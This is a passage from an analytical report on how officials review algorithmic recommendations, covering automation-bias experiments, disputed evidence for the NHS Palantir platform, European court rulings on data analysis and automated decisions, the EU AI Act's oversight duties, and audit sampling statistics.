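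The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public, and treats this as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably misleading. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved an algorithm, which gives about 524 such rounds. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they appear to cover nearly all of these. The algorithm would have been right in about half of them, so cadets would have "rejected" its advice in almost nine out of ten rounds in which it was right. Most cadets had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answers.

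Cadets sensibly gave more weight to an adviser that had been tested more. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was still going on. Members of the public treated the two advisers alike.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference. But cadets differ from other young adults in many ways, and the public answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The cadets volunteered for a small course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. For example, a cadet who rejects a wrong label on a drawing of an aeroplane might still fail to ask whether a building on a target list has become a school.

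### Advice from language models

A language model can give a paragraph of reasons with its recommendation, and officials may find those reasons harder to dismiss than a numerical score. There is little good evidence on how civil servants respond, and the nearest comparison comes from medicine. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice on all six cases, while the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had added to three of them. All 44 doctors had taken a course in using AI.

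In a small trial of 44 doctors, those given sound advice from ChatGPT scored about 85 percent and those given faulty advice scored about 73 percent. The faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice the 12-point gap. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and consult other sources. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helps doctors overall. It does show that trained professionals can follow wrong advice from a language model on questions they might otherwise have got right.

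Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Dane County data to test replacing the judge with a large language model, and the model classified defendants worse than the judge had. Removing the official is therefore not an obvious solution. Models have improved since that 2024 analysis, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would do. The trial's method could still be used to test one, since it can evaluate any system that produces a recommendation for each past case.

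### Whether human oversight protects faulty systems

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They fail to spot errors and often override the software when it is right. He also argued that the rules make it easier to adopt bad systems, because an agency can answer every criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, although she had no say in buying or designing the system.

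Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. He would then let the public review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the system.

The best reply to the first objection is De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, in which workers in Allegheny County noticed faulty scores while handling real child welfare cases. Fully automated screening would have acted on all of those scores. The cadets' results suggest that people can also learn to resist wrong advice. On this view, review fails when agencies run it badly, by giving officials too many cases or hiding the original records.

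But Allegheny's workers had advantages that many officials lack. For example, the Dutch caseworkers who checked childcare-benefit applications did not know what had raised an application's score. Green's proposal would require an agency to prove that its reviewers have what they need, so supporters of human review could accept it without changing their position. The two sides still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is missing.

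The second objection would hold even if review worked well. Novak's caseworker can correct a wrong match in one file, but she can't change the rule that gives 34 points for a second address. If officials correct enough individual cases, managers may see few complaints and conclude that the rule is fine. An override also doesn't always show independent judgement. The immigration officers in New York who overrode their risk tool in 2017 did so to detain people it would have released. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders tell soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote the orders are at fault, and training individual soldiers won't fix the problem.

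### Ways to make review work better

One remedy is to have officials commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in 2021 with 199 people recruited online. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than participants who simply got advice with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so officials may look for ways around such designs.

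In the city's office, the caseworker would record her own initial decision on Novak's claim before seeing the recommendation. This takes time, which matters if she has twenty files. It may also make her stick to her first view and reject good advice. All participants in the aircraft experiments answered first, so those results can't show whether doing so helped.

Another idea is to show officials the options that the software ranked lower, with the reasons for them. In the closest test, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported in 2024 that people who always saw a second opinion beside the software's recommendation relied less on the software both when it was wrong and when it was right, so both c and f in the formula went up. With software that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the city would gain only if c rose by more than nine times as much as f. When participants could choose whether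 to ask another person for a second opinion, they sometimes avoided the extra rejections of good advice.

Agencies can also insert known errors into a system's recommendations. In a 2008 laboratory study, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant using software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The sample was tiny, and office work differs from running a control room. Even if the result doesn't carry over, inserting errors lets an agency measure how often its staff notice them.

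Suppose the city adds one claim with a known wrong recommendation to the caseworkers' list each week, and blocks the decision from taking effect. If they catch 15 of 50 in a year, the city's estimate of c is 30 percent, with a margin of error from about 19 to 44 percent. To estimate f, it could ask experienced staff to re-decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendations. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since a caseworker who spots an absurd recommendation may still miss a doubtful match between two people named Novak. Planted errors may also make caseworkers suspicious of correct recommendations. If that raised f from 5 to 8 percent, c would have to rise from 30 to 57 percent to keep the final error rate at 11.5 percent.

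## Whether the systems improve public services

Even if Jana Novak's caseworkers caught every wrong recommendation, the city wouldn't know whether its software was worth buying, because a shared spreadsheet and two more caseworkers might have led to the same decisions. To find out, the city has to estimate what would have happened without the software. The most public argument over how to do this concerns the NHS federated data platform in England. A group of companies led by Palantir, which had already worked for the NHS during the pandemic, won the £330 million contract in 2023.

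### What scattered records cost patients

Tom Bartlett led the 150-person team that built the platform at NHS England, the service's national body. In *Inside FDP*, he describes a hospital worker who arranges discharges for 30 patients on four wards. The worker tracks them in an Excel spreadsheet and updates it after each call to a ward, a family or a care service. The colleagues who manage beds can't see the spreadsheet.

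Such delays can harm people. Nearly 350,000 patients a year spend more than three weeks in acute hospitals, and long stays raise the risk of infection and mental decline, according to NHS England's *New data-led solution reduces delays to patient discharges*. A patient who is well enough to go home but can't leave also occupies a bed that somebody else may need for surgery.

Critics of Palantir accept much of this. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warns that outdated, separate systems are common across the public sector and put citizens' data at risk. The committee also urged the government to end Palantir's NHS contract. The dispute is therefore more about whether this platform has improved care, and whether something else would have done so for less money, than about whether hospitals should join their data.

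### How the NHS platform works and who uses it

The platform sits on top of a hospital's existing systems and doesn't copy all patient records into one national database. Each NHS trust, the organisation that runs one or more hospitals, has its own copy of the platform, called an instance. The trust is the data controller for its instance, which means that it is legally responsible for how staff use the data. The regional bodies that plan and pay for care, called integrated care boards, have instances too. NHS England runs a national one for planning, and trusts remove names and NHS numbers from the data they share with it, according to Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*

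The instances share a standard format for such things as dates and medical terms, so a tool that one trust has developed can run in another. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* gives the number of trusts using or benefiting from each main tool at the end of March 2026:

| Tool | What it does | Trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients, theatre part | Helps staff fill operating slots | 39 |
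| Inpatients, waiting-list part | Flags entries that may no longer belong on the list | 37 |
| Referral-to-treatment validation | Helps staff check where each referred patient has got to | 27 |
| OPTICA | Tracks patients who are ready to leave hospital | 25 |
| Outpatients | Flags doubtful waiting-list entries | 16 |
| Cancer 360 | Follows cancer patients through tests and treatment | 5 |

By the end of May, 170 trusts had signed up to the platform and 139 were "live" on it. Just over a quarter of live trusts therefore used the most popular tool, and fewer than one in 25 used Cancer 360. NHS England counts 137 trusts as benefiting from the platform, but that includes trusts that use it for office work such as analysing data and sending in returns. A minister who tells MPs that the platform is live in 139 trusts is correct, but that figure is a poor guide to how many patients the tools affect.

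Supporters can reply that uneven use is to be expected when a system is voluntary. Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026) records a health minister telling Parliament in January 2026 that the government had not formally mandated the platform, although he added that NHS planning guidance reinforces its role. Slow uptake is a good reason not to expect a large national effect yet, but it doesn't excuse weak results at the trusts that do use a tool.

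### The 110,000 extra operations

NHS England reports that trusts with the inpatient tool carried out procedures on 111,589 more patients than in a period before they had the platform. In March 2026 the health minister Baroness Merron told the House of Lords that the platform had "enabled nearly 100,000 extra operations", according to the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

The data don't support the word "enabled". Suppose a hospital did 1,000 operations a month before it got the software and 1,100 afterwards. The software may have helped staff fill empty slots. But if the hospital also hired two anaesthetists that year, opened another theatre or had fewer strikes, those changes would have affected the total too. A before-and-after count can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. It can also hide a real benefit if the software was introduced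 in the same month as a flu epidemic.

On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect because it had not controlled for other variables. Ten days later another health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, told MPs that the platform had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

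Members of the public and journalists complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official figures. NHS England told the regulator that the earlier text had never claimed to prove causation. In July, the regulator welcomed the new caveat in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, but said NHS England's statisticians should have a stronger role in what the organisation and the health department tell the public. It also said it would monitor how ministers use the figures. The BMJ reported that NHS England's statistical teams had not cleared the numbers before publication. NHS England agreed to put the caveat on its main results page and to publish results for each trust.

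The waiting-list figures have a different problem, because removing names can shorten a list without shortening anyone's wait. NHS England says staff have asked to remove 87,842 patients from inpatient lists and 218,389 from outpatient lists, for reasons such as death or duplicate entries. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, called them "ghost patients" when he spoke to the committee. Removing them still has some value, because hospitals waste any appointments they book for them.

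A third figure, of 993,477 people removed from the waiting list through the referral-to-treatment tool, includes patients who left the list because they had been treated. Hospitals removed these patients from their lists long before the platform existed.

Merron also credited the platform with a 10 percent improvement in cancer diagnosis. By June the published figure was a 6.8 percent improvement in the share of patients who get a diagnosis or the all-clear within 28 days. That figure came from only two trusts, so a new scanner at one of them could account for much of the change.

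### Discharge delays with and without the tool

OPTICA has had the most careful test. NHS England compared the 12 months before a trust adopted it with the 12 months after, counting delay days, which are days patients spend in hospital after doctors have declared them fit to leave. The average number of delay days fell by 15.25 percent among patients who stayed at least 21 days, and by 13.58 percent among all who stayed more than a week.

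If delays were falling by 15 percent a year everywhere, for reasons unrelated to software, the average for the 12 months after any date would be 15 percent lower than the average for the 12 months before it. A hospital would see the same drop even if it had not installed the software.

A comparison group deals with this problem. In an invented example, one group of hospitals adopts the tool and a similar group doesn't:

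| | Delay days, year before | Delay days, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the tool | 10,000 | 8,500 | −15% |
| Hospitals without it | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

The second row estimates what would have happened to the first group without the tool. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, which is 2 percentage points, or 200 delay days rather than 1,500.

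The Health Foundation, a British health think tank, made such a comparison using public data and a list of participating trusts that NHS England had supplied in confidence. In its letter to the statistics regulator, it reported no meaningful difference between trusts with and without OPTICA in the level or trend of delays (Health Foundation, 2026). Trusts that adopted the tool had already been improving gradually and continued to improve at about the same rate.

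The letter also contradicts one of NHS England's success stories, which claimed that South Tyneside and Sunderland, a trust in the north-east, had cut delay days for its longest-staying patients by 37 percent. The Health Foundation found that the trust's discharge performance became markedly worse after it adopted OPTICA. Trusts write these case studies themselves, and NHS England has promised to state on its website that it does not verify them.

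*Hospitals See 'No Notable Improvement' After Using Palantir Tool* (Childs, 2026) reports that NHS England restricted one of its own analyses to long stays because it saw these as the tool's main purpose. This is a reasonable objection to any comparison that covers all delays, since a benefit for a small group may not show up in an overall average. But testing for that benefit requires comparing long stays at trusts with and without OPTICA, and the 15 percent figure compares trusts only with their own past.

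Supporters have also pointed to larger numbers. *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'* (Koopman, 2026) reports NHS data in which the tool cut delays by as much as 28 percent. That figure is the best result, so chance may account for part of it. If delays at 25 trusts rose or fell by chance, typically by about 10 percent, the trust with the largest fall would on average show a drop of about 20 percent even if the software had no effect.

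The Health Foundation's comparison has weaknesses too. Trusts chose whether to adopt OPTICA, and those expecting a bad year may have been keener to get it. Their delays might then have risen even if the tool helped, so South Tyneside's figures don't show that OPTICA did harm. Some trusts in the comparison group probably had similar software from other suppliers. In that case, the result would mean that OPTICA is no better than its rivals, but it could still be better than a spreadsheet.

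The think tank said that its findings were not a criticism of OPTICA, which staff may value for other reasons. NHS England says the tool spares them calls to find out why a patient is still on the ward. That could be worth paying for even if patients go home no sooner, but someone would have to measure the hours saved. It would also explain the result, because software can show everyone that a patient is waiting for a care home place but can't create the place.

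### Trusts with poor technology and regions with their own

Hennessy's network of NHS data officers surveyed its members about the platform, and he told MPs that the organisations with the least digital technology were clearly benefiting. He said that almost any digital system would be an improvement for a hospital that relies on spreadsheets and paper. This admission carries some weight because his own region has refused to join the platform.

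It also suggests that a national average is the wrong measure. If the tools help 20 badly equipped trusts a lot and do nothing for 20 well-equipped ones, an average understates the first group's gains and hides the second group's lack of any. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, told the same committee that results would vary with how each trust used the tools, and that staff first had to sort out a lot of poor data. It is therefore fair to allow some time for results, though a few hospitals have used these tools since 2022.

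Greater Manchester's care board, which oversees services for 2.8 million people, says its own technology is better and that the platform has unresolved security risks (Yan and Sethi, 2026, *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears*). Hennessy told MPs that the region's system could match anything the platform does for a care board. He argued it was more useful because it includes records from family doctors and adult social care.

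His claim covers planning for a whole region. He distinguished this from daily hospital work, such as filling operating slots, though he said many hospitals' patient-record systems can already do some of that too. He is also describing a system he is responsible for. Neither a list of the Manchester system's features and data sources nor a list of trusts where the national platform is live shows that patients leave hospital sooner. Nobody seems to have compared the two systems on the same measure.

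Bartlett's best argument for a national platform is that once one trust builds a tool, every other trust can use it instead of paying for its own. A small hospital that couldn't afford developers gets the same software as a large one. Greater Manchester's experience weakens the argument a little, because several regions that bought from the supplier Graphnet also shared dashboards with one another. Sharing requires common data standards and some central organisation, which the NHS could in principle provide with a different supplier or several.

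### What the benefits are worth

The original business case estimated benefits of about £780 million over seven years. Dunn (2024), in *Federated Data Platform Programme*, a summary by the official who answers to Parliament for the health department's spending, divides them into three kinds:

| Kind of benefit | Over seven years |
|---|---|
| Savings that release cash | £304.9 million |
| Savings that don't release cash | £282.3 million |
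| Benefits to society | £189.6 million |

How staff use the time they save matters in a dispute about value for money. If software saves each of 1,000 nurses 20 minutes a day, the hospital still pays the same wages, so it gains only if the nurses use those minutes for something useful.

Dunn also reports a benefit-cost ratio of 4.92, or £4.92 in benefits for each pound of cost. Dividing £780 million by 4.92 gives a cost of about £159 million, less than half the value of Palantir's contract. The business case may include only the platform's costs beyond existing spending, or use future sums adjusted to today's value, but the summary doesn't explain the calculation.

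Later projections are much less favourable, with a lifetime cost of £1.1 billion and benefits of £808 million (Marcus, 2026, *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS's fragmented governance problem?*). On those figures, the NHS gets back 73 pence for each pound. In April 2026, however, a minister told MPs that the benefits could reach £2.4 billion over time, more than twice the projected cost.

Whether the platform looks like a good investment depends on the forecast of its benefits, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it. If OPTICA causes a 15 percent fall in delays, the hospitals that use it save a lot of bed days. If the true effect is close to zero, that part of the forecast is wrong, whatever value the accountants assign to a bed. The costs are also uncertain. Hennessy told MPs that nobody has properly established what trusts spend locally to adopt the platform.

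### An eight-day police trial

There is less evidence from the police. When Bedfordshire Police tried Palantir's software for eight days, officers reviewed 62 percent more child-protection incidents.

If 100 incidents arrive each week and officers can review only 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and any of those files might describe a child in danger. With a 62 percent increase, officers could review about 130 a week, enough to handle the new cases and start on the old ones.

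But the trial measured the quantity of officers' work and not its quality. If they worked the same hours, each review took 38 percent less time. They may have saved that time by no longer logging in to one system after another, in which case the children were no worse off. They may also have read less of each file. To find out, the force could ask experienced officers to review a sample of the same incidents without the software and count the warnings each method missed.

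The eight-day trial was also very short. Staff often work harder when they know managers are watching, and one quiet week can make any method look fast. The result is a good reason to run a longer trial in which some teams use the software and others don't, and to record how many children get help and how soon. It isn't enough to justify buying the software for every force in the country.

London's Metropolitan Police says its pilot brings together, for the first time, data that it already lawfully holds. This statement covers what officers can now look up, but not whether they solve more crimes or protect more victims.

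### A fairer test

NHS England has commissioned Imperial College to evaluate the platform independently, starting with OPTICA and the inpatient tools. The final report isn't due until April 2029 (thomaster, blog post, *the test that comes too late*). The government plans to keep the current contract until 2029 and start a new tender in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Officials will therefore have to write the requirements for the next platform before they have the full results for this one, though Imperial could publish some of them early.

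The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, doesn't appear to have published a report on the platform either. In April 2026 an MP cited the office for the claim that Palantir had partly delivered only three or four of 13 core capabilities (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but the figure doesn't seem to come from a published audit. The office's *Work in progress* listed a winter 2026/27 study on integrating patient records.

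Different joining dates can help analysts compare trusts, although NHS England told the regulator that they make comparisons difficult. Analysts can compare a trust that has just adopted a tool with one that will adopt it a year later, since both have shown that they want it. The comparison is stronger if a lottery decides who goes first. In spring 2026, more than 100 trusts live on the platform were not yet using OPTICA. If 60 of them volunteered, NHS England could pick 30 by lottery to get it at once and give it to the other 30 after a year. This would be fair to patients as long as NHS England couldn't install the tool everywhere at once, since some hospitals would have to wait anyway.

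If the yearly change in delays typically varies by about 10 percentage points between trusts, a study with 30 trusts in each group would estimate OPTICA's effect with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. It could detect a 15 percent fall in delays, but not a 2 percent fall. Researchers should also count patients readmitted within a month, so that a trust can't improve its score by sending people home too early.

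A lottery among these trusts would still compare OPTICA only with whatever they use now. To find out whether the NHS needs this supplier, NHS England could give a third group of trusts a rival product or a tool that hospitals already have in their patient-record systems, with the same funding for training and help cleaning up their data.

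## Legal limits and independent checks

A trial can test whether a platform gets patients home sooner, but whether the agency had the right to join their records is a legal question. Courts in Germany and the Netherlands have stopped governments from combining data under statutes that were too loose. In each case the judges ruled on the statute and did not test the software.

### When German police may search across databases

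In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software and named it hessenDATA. The state parliament passed a law for it a year later, and Hamburg passed a nearly identical one in 2019 but never used it. Both laws let police analyse their combined records to avert a danger to certain protected interests, or as a precaution against serious crimes before any specific danger existed.

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the precautionary power in both states. It did not examine the power to avert danger, because the complainants had not shown how that part might violate their rights, so the police kept it. According to Hesse's own figures, given in the court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them under the precautionary power.

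Hesse argued that police missed valuable clues because their databases were separate. It pointed to the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group whose murders exposed how poorly German police forces shared information. The court accepted that automated analysis can reveal signs of serious crime that less intrusive methods would not find as effectively. Joining police records is therefore constitutional in principle, and the dispute is about the conditions under which police may do it.

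The court identified two intrusions into people's control over their own data. The first occurs when police use data for a new purpose. For example, a burglary victim gives officers her phone number so that they can call her, and they later use it in a search for drug dealers. The new purpose must be about as important as the one that justified collecting the data. The second intrusion comes from the analysis, which can produce a profile that none of the original records contained. The victim's number, a car seen near her home and a cousin's arrest might together make her look like a gang member.

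The seriousness of this second intrusion depends on how much data the software may use and what it may do with them. The stronger the intrusion, the better the police's grounds must be:

| What the law lets the software do | Grounds the police need |
|---|---|
| Analyse broad data with far-reaching methods | An identifiable danger to life, liberty or something similarly weighty |
| Analyse less data, or use more limited methods | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or weaker grounds if the interest is especially weighty |
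| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only dangerous places | Respect for the purpose of the original collection may be enough |

The Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), explains that the two laws allowed the most serious kind of intrusion because they limited neither the data nor the methods. Police could have searched for statistical oddities or let software rate how dangerous a person was. Yet the laws did not require an identifiable danger, which means that facts already point to a foreseeable harm and not merely that crime is possible.

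Hesse replied that its officers searched only after someone had committed a crime or been suspected of one. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, including uses that the technology could not yet support. This reasoning suits platforms that customers can extend, because under a broad enough law a police force could buy a search tool and later add risk scores without asking parliament again.

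A legislature can require weaker grounds if it writes limits into the statute. The Federal Constitutional Court lists several, such as using only data about suspects and their close contacts, excluding biometric data, making officers add files by hand and capping the number of automatic matching steps. In the meantime, the court let Hesse keep using its system until the end of September 2023, provided officers had specific facts suggesting that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. Officers could not use data from phone taps or informants, and they had to write down their reasons in each case.

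The court did not decide whether the states' oversight procedures and safeguards for artificial intelligence were adequate. Its thresholds also do not make matches more accurate, so police with a strong reason to search can still identify the wrong J. Novák.

Bavaria was preparing its own Palantir-based system, VeRA. On the day of the ruling, its interior minister announced a new legal basis for VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), and promised to tell parliament the result of a source code review by the Fraunhofer Institute SIT, a German research institute. The state passed the law in 2024. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that the law exposes too many uninvolved people to analysis on grounds that are too weak. Federal interior minister Nancy Faeser decided against the software in 2023, but her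 successor, Alexander Dobrindt, reopened the question in 2025. A federal law would have to meet the same thresholds.

### The risk model the Dutch state would not show

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined data from several agencies to find people worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, housing and taxes. The Hague District Court wrote in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it is "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would not qualify.

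SyRI worked much like the formula for Jana Novak's claim. Each indicator added points to a person's score, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above the cutoff made the person a potential hit. Ministry analysts then removed what they took to be false alarms and sent a risk report to the agencies. The report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it existed.

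The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The state would not disclose the indicators or the model, saying that people could then adjust their behaviour. The judges said they could not check the state's description. They accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. But without insight into the model, or other safeguards to make up for the secrecy, they could not find the intrusion proportionate. They ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

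The analysts' human check was not a sufficient safeguard for SyRI, because outsiders could not see how they made the final selection. The law also did not require independent review before a project began. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

By the time of the ruling, the state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas, which the claimants called discriminatory. The court held that this choice of neighbourhoods was not necessarily unlawful, but that there was a risk, which it could not assess, that SyRI made links based on poverty or immigrant background. The state lost because it could not show that SyRI avoided such links, not because the court found that SyRI had picked the wrong people. A similar system with published indicators and an outside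 reviewer might therefore survive the same challenge.

### When a score counts as a decision

The claimants also argued that a risk report was an automated decision of the kind that EU data protection law restricts. The Hague court said the report had a significant effect on people's lives but did not rule on whether it was such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered a very similar question three years later.

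Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or a law permits them and protects the people affected.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it harder for an agency to avoid these limits by having an official sign the decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent it a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because banks drew strongly on it and almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

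The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Novak is in a similar position when her caseworker sees a 74 without the reasons for it.

The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision in one office and only as information in another. The court did not say how often people need to follow a score for it to play a "determining role". A high rate of agreement would not settle whether it does, and comparing cases decided with and without the score would give better evidence. No such comparison is necessary where a payment stops automatically after five days of silence, as in one possible design of Novak's screen, because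 no official has decided anything.

A person subject to an automated decision can also demand an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company behind the check must describe which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to say how different data would have changed the result. Novak, for example, could simply be told that without the parking permit her claim would have scored 40, below the threshold of 60.

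In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states dropped the change in a later draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### How much the human has to do

Article 22 does not apply to national defence, or to police work, which a separate EU directive covers with a similar rule. Its wording leaves room for argument about how much human involvement takes a decision out of its scope. Britain tried to settle this in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

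A caseworker who approves twenty suspensions in two minutes would probably fail the British test, and one who phones the claimants and reads their letters would pass. Many caseworkers fall somewhere in between, because they open the file, look at the score and agree. The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority the person needs. The consequences of failing are milder than in the EU. For most data, British law now allows solely automated decisions if the agency informs people, hears their objections and lets them contest the result before a human. It keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health records.

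Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, as well as many uses in policing and migration. Agencies that use such a system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it.

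An agency could meet all these requirements even if its reviewers made its decisions worse, because Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to override the system's recommendations but not that they override the right ones.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) says legislators handled the AI Act separately from other digital reforms because that deadline was so close. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, and the duties for uses such as benefits and policing now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use have longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

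The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An army's targeting software is therefore exempt, but if a police force uses the same product to rank suspects, that use is covered. Armies must still follow the laws of war, including the duty to verify targets, but no EU AI regulator will check whether a commander had time to read the evidence.

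In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for civilian agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees those decisions. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. National-security systems are exempt.

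The American definition, like the SCHUFA ruling, is based on how much the decision depends on the output. In Germany a court judged this by looking at what banks did with the scores, whereas American agencies classify their own software. Homeland Security itself decided that ELITE's addresses were not a principal basis for significant decisions. An outsider could test that claim only with records of how officers used the app.

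### The records an auditor needs

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor has to see what the official saw at the time, which is rarely what the system shows today. For Novak's claim she would need the following:

| Record | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|
| Version of the data | Whether the register still listed the second adult that day |
| Full list of candidates | Which claims the software left out, and whether they were more urgent |
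| Scores, formula and threshold | Whether the 74 follows from the rules then in force |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the caseworker could see the doubtful match and which buttons she had |
| Time spent on review | Whether she could have read the file |
| Override and reason | Whether she departed from the advice, and why |
| Outcome | Whether the claim was in fact wrong |

Each missing row prevents the auditor from checking a different explanation. If she doesn't know which version of the data was used, she may run the formula on a corrected register, get 34 points and wrongly conclude that the software malfunctioned. Without the candidate list, she can judge whether the twenty claims on the screen deserved attention, but not whether the twenty-first deserved it more. If the log shows only that the caseworker clicked "suspend", the auditor can't tell whether the decision was made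 carefully.

The review time for a single file can mislead. A caseworker who leaves a file open during lunch seems thorough, and an experienced one may spot an obvious error in 30 seconds. Review times are more useful across many files. If a team approves half of its suspensions within ten seconds of opening the file, its members can't have read the letters attached to those files.

Outcomes are the hardest to collect because the city usually learns them only for the claims it investigated. Random checks of low-scoring claims would help here too. In the invented figures used earlier, a threshold of 60 left 4,700 claims unflagged, 130 of them wrong. Checking 300 of those 4,700 at random would find about eight wrong claims, enough to show that the software misses some but only to give a rough estimate of how many.

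A full log of what officials looked at is a sensitive database about both the officials and the public, and privacy law gives agencies reason to delete it. The Hague District Court notes that data on people without a risk report had to be destroyed within four weeks of the analysis. That protected those people, but nobody could later check whether SyRI had overlooked fraud or searched more heavily among one group. The AI Act will require agencies to keep logs for at least six months, but a claimant who discovers an error after a year may find that the evidence is gone. An agency can reduce the conflict between privacy and later checks by keeping a small random sample for longer, with names removed and access restricted, and deleting the rest on time.

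### What a sample can prove

Auditors can rarely check every decision, so they check a random sample. Suppose an auditor examines 300 decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A system that is wrong at least 1 percent of the time would therefore produce an error-free sample less than one time in twenty. In statistical terms, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 percent.

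A quick way to get this bound is to divide three by the number of cases. To push it down to 0.1 percent, the auditor needs about 3,000 clean cases. The bound rises quickly once she finds errors:

| Errors found in 300 cases | Share of the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

A sample with no errors is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year could have no errors in a sample of 300 and still make close to 1,000 mistakes a year, an error rate of about 1 percent. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors in the cases she reviews, perhaps because the file omits the letter that would reveal them, the upper bound on the error rate doubles to 2 percent.

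If 5 percent of claimants have Turkish names, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. If the auditor finds no errors among those 15, the upper bound on the group's error rate is still 18 percent, so the audit provides almost no evidence about whether the system treats them fairly. The auditor has to draw a separate sample of 300 from that group to get the same 1 percent bound.

All these figures apply only if the auditor picks the cases. If the agency picks them, or if she can draw only from cases that officials reviewed, the figures do not apply to the rest. Sampling estimates how common errors are, but it can miss a particular one. If one building on a list of 1,000 targets is a school, a random sample of 300 has only a 30 percent chance of including it. For mistakes that must not happen even once, a simple automatic check of every entry, such as the date of its newest evidence, is more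 useful than a careful review of a few hundred.

### What keeps auditors out

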